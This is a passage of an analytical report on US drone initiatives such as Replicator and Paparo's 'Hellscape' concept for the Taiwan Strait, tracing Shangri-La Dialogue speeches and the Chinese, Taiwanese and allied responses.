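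General Timothy Haugh, the head of US Cyber Command, was the American speaker at that year's session on AI. He discussed norms and cyber defence, and promised that the United States would use AI responsibly, ethically and securely, contrasting this with states that use it to control their societies. He also promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that 55 countries had endorsed.

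On the same panel, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, went further. She called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and warned that armed forces were increasingly using such weapons without human intervention. IISS does not record Haugh discussing Replicator, or any other plan to buy autonomous systems, in his opening remarks. Anduril, which makes Replicator's Ghost-X reconnaissance drone, was one of the Dialogue's sponsors.

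### Paparo's interview and the Hellscape concept

On 31 May 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the new head of Indo-Pacific Command, spoke on a panel about deterrence with Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In his prepared remarks, *Opening Remarks at the IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (Paparo, 2024), he listed "advances in unmanned capabilities" among the developments that make deterrence harder, along with cyber warfare and ballistic missiles. He also counted the rise of AI among a set of "grave challenges". He did not present drones as an American solution, and he did not mention Replicator or Hellscape.

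He defined deterrence as the result of capability, will, and the potential adversary's awareness of both. By that definition, a wholly secret plan would not deter anyone. Paparo contributed to that awareness in an interview on the sidelines with Josh Rogin, a columnist for the Washington Post.

Rogin's column appeared on 10 June. In the passage reproduced by iSideWith, a political opinion website, Paparo expects China to try to overwhelm Taiwan with a massive attack and little warning. He thinks Xi Jinping wants to avoid Vladimir Putin's experience in Ukraine, where a failed first assault turned into a long war of attrition. To deny China a quick victory, US forces would release thousands of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft into the invasion fleet's path as soon as it started across the strait. "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape," Paparo said, using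 capabilities that he described as classified. He aimed to make the invaders' lives "utterly miserable for a month" and so buy himself "the time for the rest of everything".

The drones in Hellscape are meant to delay a Chinese invasion fleet while Taiwanese, American and partner forces mount a full response, not to win the war. That aim is more modest than the name suggests, but it would still be hard for drones to achieve.

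The strait is about 180 kilometres wide, and a ship making 20 knots would cross it in roughly five hours. Drones that have to meet the fleet on the way must already be close, whether on Taiwan, on nearby islands or aboard vessels and aircraft within reach. A small drone in a warehouse on Guam, some 2,700 kilometres away, could not arrive in time. Paparo later cautioned against expecting too much of small drones across Pacific distances. A month of fighting would also use up many drones, particularly if they are loitering munitions. Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by mid-2025, a year after the interview, so it could not by itself have filled the strait with thousands then.

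Replicator was a way of buying equipment, while Hellscape is an idea about how to fight with it. People often treat them as one project, and they clearly fit together. Indo-Pacific Command was Replicator's main customer and had been using the word "Hellscape" since August 2023, the month of Hicks's announcement. But Rogin appears to have made the connection in the column himself, since Paparo's quoted words refer only to classified capabilities. Paparo's interview is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon had assigned Replicator's drones to Hellscape.

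Several outlets also wrongly reported that Paparo set out Hellscape in a speech at the Dialogue. Taipei Times (2024) correctly places his conversation with Rogin on the sidelines, and the transcript of his panel remarks does not describe the concept. The error makes Hellscape sound more official than it was. A speech would have suggested that Washington had decided to advertise the plan in front of the Chinese delegation, whereas Paparo was telling Rogin what he, as a commander, wanted to be able to do.

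Even so, Paparo's remarks were sensitive because the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. He had described American forces going into action the moment a Chinese fleet moved. Greggo, in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, calls the Hellscape strategy "a shaky attempt at deterrence". The worry is reasonable, because a plan that starts "as soon as" the ships sail leaves a president only hours to decide. But commanders have to prepare for wars their governments may choose not to enter, and an admiral's interview cannot commit a president to one.

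In a report for CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell design a hellscape that Taiwan would run itself. It would rely on large numbers of weapons made on the island and would not assume that US forces were coming. This would remove the question of who in Washington gives the order and shorten the distances involved, but Taiwan would have to build the drones and do the fighting.

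### Hegseth in 2025 and 2026

In his first Dialogue speech, in 2025, Pete Hegseth kept much of Austin's industrial agenda and focused it more on cheap drones. He said the Partnership for Indo-Pacific Industrial Resilience, which grew out of the 2024 Statement of Principles, would work on common standards for small drones. If allies agree on radios, batteries and connectors, a factory in one country can supply the forces of several, and the larger orders may bring prices down. Common standards could also help allied manufacturers compete with China's DJI.

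Hegseth also described a first exchange between US and Indian government and industry experts, intended to produce and field autonomous systems, according to Defence Connect. The exchange was part of the US–India Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance and was still far from production. Austin had offered India joint work on "key defense platforms" two years earlier, so the focus had moved towards the kind of equipment Replicator was buying.

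A year later, on 30 May 2026, Hegseth (2026) did not mention Replicator, DIU, drones, autonomy or AI in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*. He again rejected "utopian idealism", as he had in his January memorandum on AI, but this time he was talking about alliances.

He spoke mainly about allies' defence spending. He called South Korea's decision to raise its defence budget to 3.5 per cent of national income the standard for everyone, and said that President Trump planned to spend $1.5 trillion on American defence. "We don't need more conferences. We need more combat power," he said, and asked for "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs". The only weapon he named for joint production was the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that the United States hopes to build with India. He promised that American industry would make weapons "at scale, at speed, and at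 a reasonable price". This is close to the reasoning behind Replicator, but he did not apply it to drones.

This changed how the US used the technology in diplomacy. In 2023 Austin had said that "we are committed to sharing the advances that we've made", and presented joint projects as a benefit of partnership. Hegseth made cooperation a reward for defence spending. "Model allies" that spent enough would move to the front of the line for arms sales, industrial collaboration and intelligence, while those that did not would face "a clear shift in how we do business". A minister who wanted to know what American drones or AI might do for their own forces would have learned the conditions for access but very little about the technology.

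"Combat power" could include cheap drones. Hegseth also said that he wanted a "denial defense" in the western Pacific, meaning a defense that prevents quick gains by force, and thousands of uncrewed systems in the Taiwan Strait would fit that description. He may have left them out because he wanted to talk about money. He may also have wanted to avoid provoking Beijing. He promised an approach that was "strong, quiet, clear", and describing a hellscape would not have been quiet. He also said that relations with China were better than they had been in many years and noted that Trump had met Xi two weeks earlier.

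In Singapore that weekend, outside the speeches, the AUKUS partners told reporters about a new joint project on payloads, the equipment that undersea drones carry. The project falls under the second part of AUKUS, which covers advanced military technology, while the first provides Australia's submarines. Hegseth praised Australia in his speech for investing in "real combat power" but did not mention AUKUS.

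## How China and the region responded

Kathleen Hicks and Admiral Paparo both spoke publicly about forces whose details they kept secret, because they thought the publicity might help prevent a war. This can work only if Chinese leaders notice the plans, believe that the United States can carry them out, and conclude that invading Taiwan would bring heavier losses than they had expected. Even if the publicity fails to deter them, the drones might still be useful in a war.

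Hicks and Sherman write that intelligence experts helped the Replicator team choose its public wording before the launch, and that the PLA was one of the intended audiences.

### Beijing noticed

Chinese state television covered Replicator within days. In 2023 China Central Television's "Defense Review" ran a segment called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China", in which a newscaster stood beside a hologram of Hicks in a virtual room overlooking the Pentagon. A year later the broadcaster's military channel spent half an hour on the initiative, with studio analysts, AI-generated graphics and talk of an American "conspiracy". The opening sequence showed text from Hicks's launch speech.

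Hicks and Sherman took the broadcasts as a sign that their words "had touched a nerve". The broadcasts show that Beijing was paying attention, but they are poor evidence of alarm. A military channel has reason to cover an American plan "against China" whether or not it worries anyone in the Chinese command.

China's defence ministry responded to Hellscape on 27 June 2024, when its spokesman Senior Colonel Wu Qian took a question about it at his regular news conference. *Ministry of National Defense's response to US threats and intimidation*, posted on China Daily's online forum by the user sunnylin01 (2024), reproduces an English text in which Wu says that people who want to turn others' homeland into hell "should get ready for burning in hell themselves" and calls the American plans "crazy and inhumane".

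Translations of Wu's words differ in how extreme they make him sound. The Russian state news agency TASS quotes him as saying "madness in the extreme". *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, uses "extremely psychotic", which is probably a translation of the same phrase.

"Threats and intimidation never work on us," Wu added. A government that felt deterred would say this too, so the denial is little evidence of whether China was deterred. Wu's comments on Taiwan in the same answer are more interesting. He warned supporters of independence that Washington would abandon them as "a useless pawn". A day earlier, Beijing had said that America's true intention was to destroy Taiwan for its own interests, according to *'Hellscape' remarks send 'dangerous signal'* (Zhang, 2024) in China Daily.

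Paparo's use of the word "hellscape" made it easy for Beijing to argue that American protection was itself dangerous. He meant a hell for an invasion fleet, but the strait runs along Taiwan's own coast, and Taiwanese voters could reasonably worry about living next to it. Anyone arguing for publicising Hellscape has to weigh this drawback.

### Whether Beijing thinks it would work

Chinese commentators mostly treated the plans as fantasy. Morris's *Chinese Military Fires Back at US Navy Commander's Hellscape Comments* reports that Wang Yunfei, a retired Chinese naval officer, told the state-controlled Global Times that Hellscape was "wishful thinking". In another Global Times article, Guo's *美军印太司令扬言让台海变“地狱”*, experts called Paparo's words naked intimidation. They warned that the United States would suffer unbearable consequences if it intervened with crewed or uncrewed weapons, but did not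 explain why the drones would fail.

Easton reports that the PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger", unable and unwilling to defend Taiwan, and suggested that all the island's defenders would be dead before American help arrived. The outlet thus denied that the United States had the capability or the will, both of which Paparo had named in Singapore as parts of deterrence.

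The argument about time is stronger than the insult, but it depends on how close the drones would be when a war starts, and neither side has disclosed that.

By 2025 Chinese writers could cite American evidence of setbacks in the Pentagon's drone plans. Wu's Global Times article, *产能明显不足,性能难以达标,美军无人装备计划接连遇挫* ("Production capacity clearly insufficient, performance below standard, US military's uncrewed equipment plans suffer repeated setbacks"), relies heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which had blamed Pentagon bureaucracy, an industry with little experience of cheap uncrewed weapons, and poor thinking about the conditions the drones would have to fight in. The article contrasts these problems with what Hicks had promised.

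Hicks had announced a number and a date so that Beijing would take the plan seriously, but these also gave Chinese journalists a simple way to judge it a failure. Secrecy about deliveries then made their criticism hard to answer. Chinese intelligence may know more than the public does, but if the programme was as far behind as it appears, that knowledge would not necessarily have impressed Beijing.

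Easton finds that Chinese specialists respect the plans more than official spokesmen do. Many military experts accept the central idea of using large numbers of cheap drones and see it as one of the keys to future warfare. Some have studied how Hellscape and Replicator could change the balance of forces around Taiwan. Overall, Easton judges that the Communist Party authorities find the ideas "disquieting" but are probably not convinced that the American efforts have succeeded.

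That judgement fits the rest of the evidence, and it complicates the deterrence argument. A Chinese planner could admire the idea and still expect the Pentagon to carry it out badly. That planner might rush to build defences before the United States fixes its production problems, or might even prefer to fight sooner.

### Whether an invasion looks more costly

The PLA probably already knew some of what Paparo conveyed. The US National Defense University's *Taming the Hegemon*, a study of Chinese thinking about American intervention, concludes that the PLA expects the United States to fight for Taiwan and that Xi Jinping appears to agree. This conflicts with the paper-tiger argument's claim that the United States is unwilling to fight. It also means that another hint of American resolve adds little. If Hellscape deters, it does so mainly by making Chinese officers expect to lose more ships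 and more time.

According to the university's study, China's civilian leaders might in future think American intervention less likely than their military advisers do, so Washington needs to persuade both groups. Drone specialists who write for other specialists could be convinced without changing the minds of the people who would order an invasion.

Some of the Chinese observers in Easton's study see Hellscape as a ploy as well as a war plan. They think Washington wants to weaken China's determination and impose costs, forcing Beijing to react to American moves. They are right about the purpose, but China would still have to spend money on defences against a swarm it could not safely dismiss.

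The experts propose several broad responses:

- **Shipborne lasers.** Once a ship has one, each shot costs little, which would remove much of the cheap drone's cost advantage. A laser still needs time on each target, and cloud or sea spray weakens the beam.
- **Better intelligence and electronic warfare.** Chinese forces could find the drones earlier and jam the radio links that many of them need. Drones that can operate without a link would be harder to stop this way, which is one reason that autonomy matters to both sides.
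- **Attacks on American logistics.** Destroying drones in warehouses or transport ships is easier than shooting them down one at a time. Depending on where those supplies were, it could also mean attacking American bases in allied countries and widening the war.

The US Army War College's *Rethinking Denial*, from January 2025, finds notable limitations in the PLA's existing defences against drones. It nevertheless predicts that Chinese progress on lasers, high-energy microwaves and electronic warfare will pose a serious challenge to the American Hellscape plan. Drones that would overwhelm a Chinese fleet one year may therefore be much less effective a few years later, so late delivery could weaken the plan as well as delay it.

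China is also building its own drones, and it had a strong reason to study cheap ones regardless of Replicator or what Hicks and Paparo said. Chen's *PLA mulls drone-only island blockade while US plans drone-only intervention* describes a simulation by PLA engineers of a drone swarm blockading an island. The engineers' paper came out on 5 June 2024, five days before the column that carried Paparo's interview, so it cannot have been a reply to that interview. Lee and Bondar's *Learning Without Bleeding* (2026) traces how the PLA has used lessons from the drone war in Ukraine to change its training, procurement, hardware and forces.

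The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow* covers a display in late 2024 that included a 450-ton uncrewed submarine. Beijing presented such weapons as a deterrent and as a reason why Washington had scaled back Hellscape. The claim that Washington had retreated is weak. Paparo had said that drones would contribute to Taiwan's defence but not decide the outcome, which is a reasonable clarification after a lurid headline.

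The most direct evidence that drones raise the losses China would expect from an invasion comes from Taiwan. In May 2026, according to the Taipei Times, an unnamed Taiwanese national security official cited intelligence that the PLA had assessed what would happen if Taiwan adopted the strategy, and had foreseen significant losses with "no chance of victory". If accurate, the report would support the case for deterrence. But it rests on one anonymous official, whose government had an obvious interest in making drones look effective. It also concerns drones that Taiwan might deploy, so it does not show whether the PLA feared Replicator.

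Public sources reveal little about what Xi or the senior command believes. Spokesmen have reason to sound unafraid, engineers who want money for lasers have reason to take American drone swarms seriously, and Chinese officers cannot freely publish a conclusion that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. There is strong evidence that Beijing noticed the US initiatives, but only weak evidence that it expects the United States to deliver them. No public source shows that Replicator or Hellscape has made Chinese leaders less willing to invade.

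### Chinese conduct at the Dialogue

Almost all of these reactions came from Beijing in the weeks and years after the speeches. Paparo's interview appeared eight days after the 2024 Dialogue ended, so Chinese delegates could not have responded to it in Singapore.

In 2024 Chinese delegates' questions and press remarks concerned American alliances far more than American drones. They suspected, for example, that Washington was building an Asian version of NATO. In his speech, Defence Minister Dong Jun warned Taiwan's "secessionists and their patrons". China Daily's *Washington will not be able to make a jar big enough* (2024) quotes him as saying that defeating them would be as easy as "catching a turtle in a jar". A few days later the newspaper complained that his warning seemed to have "fallen on deaf ears".

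Dong did not attend in 2025 or 2026, so no Chinese minister was there to answer Pete Hegseth in person, including on his 2025 proposals for common standards for small drones. Dong's absence is not good evidence of a reaction to those proposals or to Replicator. China did not always send a minister in earlier years, and it could have had many reasons for not sending one to a general security summit.

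### Whose hellscape?

Paparo's interview raised hopes in Taiwan, but also an uncomfortable question about who would do the fighting. In FTV News' *US reveals 'Hellscape' plan for countering China in Taiwan Strait* (2024), Shu Hsiao-huang, an analyst at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, saw the US Navy as learning from Ukraine's success against Russian warships. Ukraine is an encouraging example for a smaller country facing a larger fleet, but it launched its own drones from its own coast and did not need an American president's order to do so.

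Taiwan also has a geographic reason to want its own version. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the American concept would need expensive, long-range drones flown from distant bases, while Taiwan could use the cheap, short-range kinds that have worked in Ukraine. The article also argues that Taiwan has a deeper problem, which buying the right drones would not solve, because it lacks a "theory of victory", a clear account of how its weapons would together defeat an invasion.

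The US think tank CNAS has proposed a drone "hellscape" that Taiwan would run itself. Taiwan already has what analysts call a "porcupine strategy", which relies on many small, mobile weapons to make the island painful to attack. The plan would add layers of uncrewed systems. Long-range aerial, surface and undersea drones would hit Chinese ships and aircraft well before they reached the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*, and other systems would wait closer in.

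A Taiwanese hellscape would counter the Chinese claim that America is unwilling to fight, since Taiwan's own forces would launch the drones. It is more vulnerable to the other half of the paper-tiger argument, because the drones, their crews and the factories making replacements would all be within reach of Chinese missiles from the first hour. Enough drones would have to survive the bombardment to meet the fleet, so hiding and dispersing them matters as much as buying them.

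In August 2026 Taiwan's legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion for uncrewed systems and the industry that makes them, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (2026). That averages NT$40 billion a year, or a little over $1 billion, compared with roughly $500 million a year for Replicator's first round. Some of Taiwan's money is for developing the industry, so not all of it will go on drones. The money must also come through the ordinary annual budget, where political deadlock could delay it and leave Taiwan with its own version of the "valley of death".

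### Singapore and the allies

Singapore responded with a narrow, practical agreement with DIU that helps protect ships and ports without committing the country to a war over Taiwan. Singapore trains with both the Chinese and US armed forces, and an agreement on a shared technical problem is easier to defend at home and in Beijing than support for Hellscape would be.

Singapore's public position on military AI is similarly careful. Since 2021 its defence ministry has said that its military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Singapore has also endorsed the voluntary American declaration on military AI that General Haugh promoted at the 2024 Dialogue. These positions are consistent with working with DIU but do not amount to approval of Replicator, since Singapore could want better ways to stop drones and still be wary of autonomous attack.

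Southeast Asian governments have acted together mainly on rules and cooperation. In February 2025 the defence ministers of ASEAN, then the region's ten-member bloc, adopted a joint statement on AI in defence. It gave them a shared position on a technology that some of their forces had hardly begun to use, without requiring them to choose between American and Chinese military plans.

American allies have acquired or sought uncrewed systems of their own. Japan's defence ministry requested funding in the fiscal 2026 budget for SHIELD, a coastal defence that would combine uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. SHIELD resembles Hellscape because it would use many uncrewed systems to keep an invader away from a coast. In September 2025 Australia committed A$1.7 billion to Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine from Anduril, which also supplies Replicator. The Philippine navy has small uncrewed boats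 provided by the United States. But the war in Ukraine had shown defence ministries what cheap drones could do, so these efforts are not evidence that any of the three governments was following Replicator.
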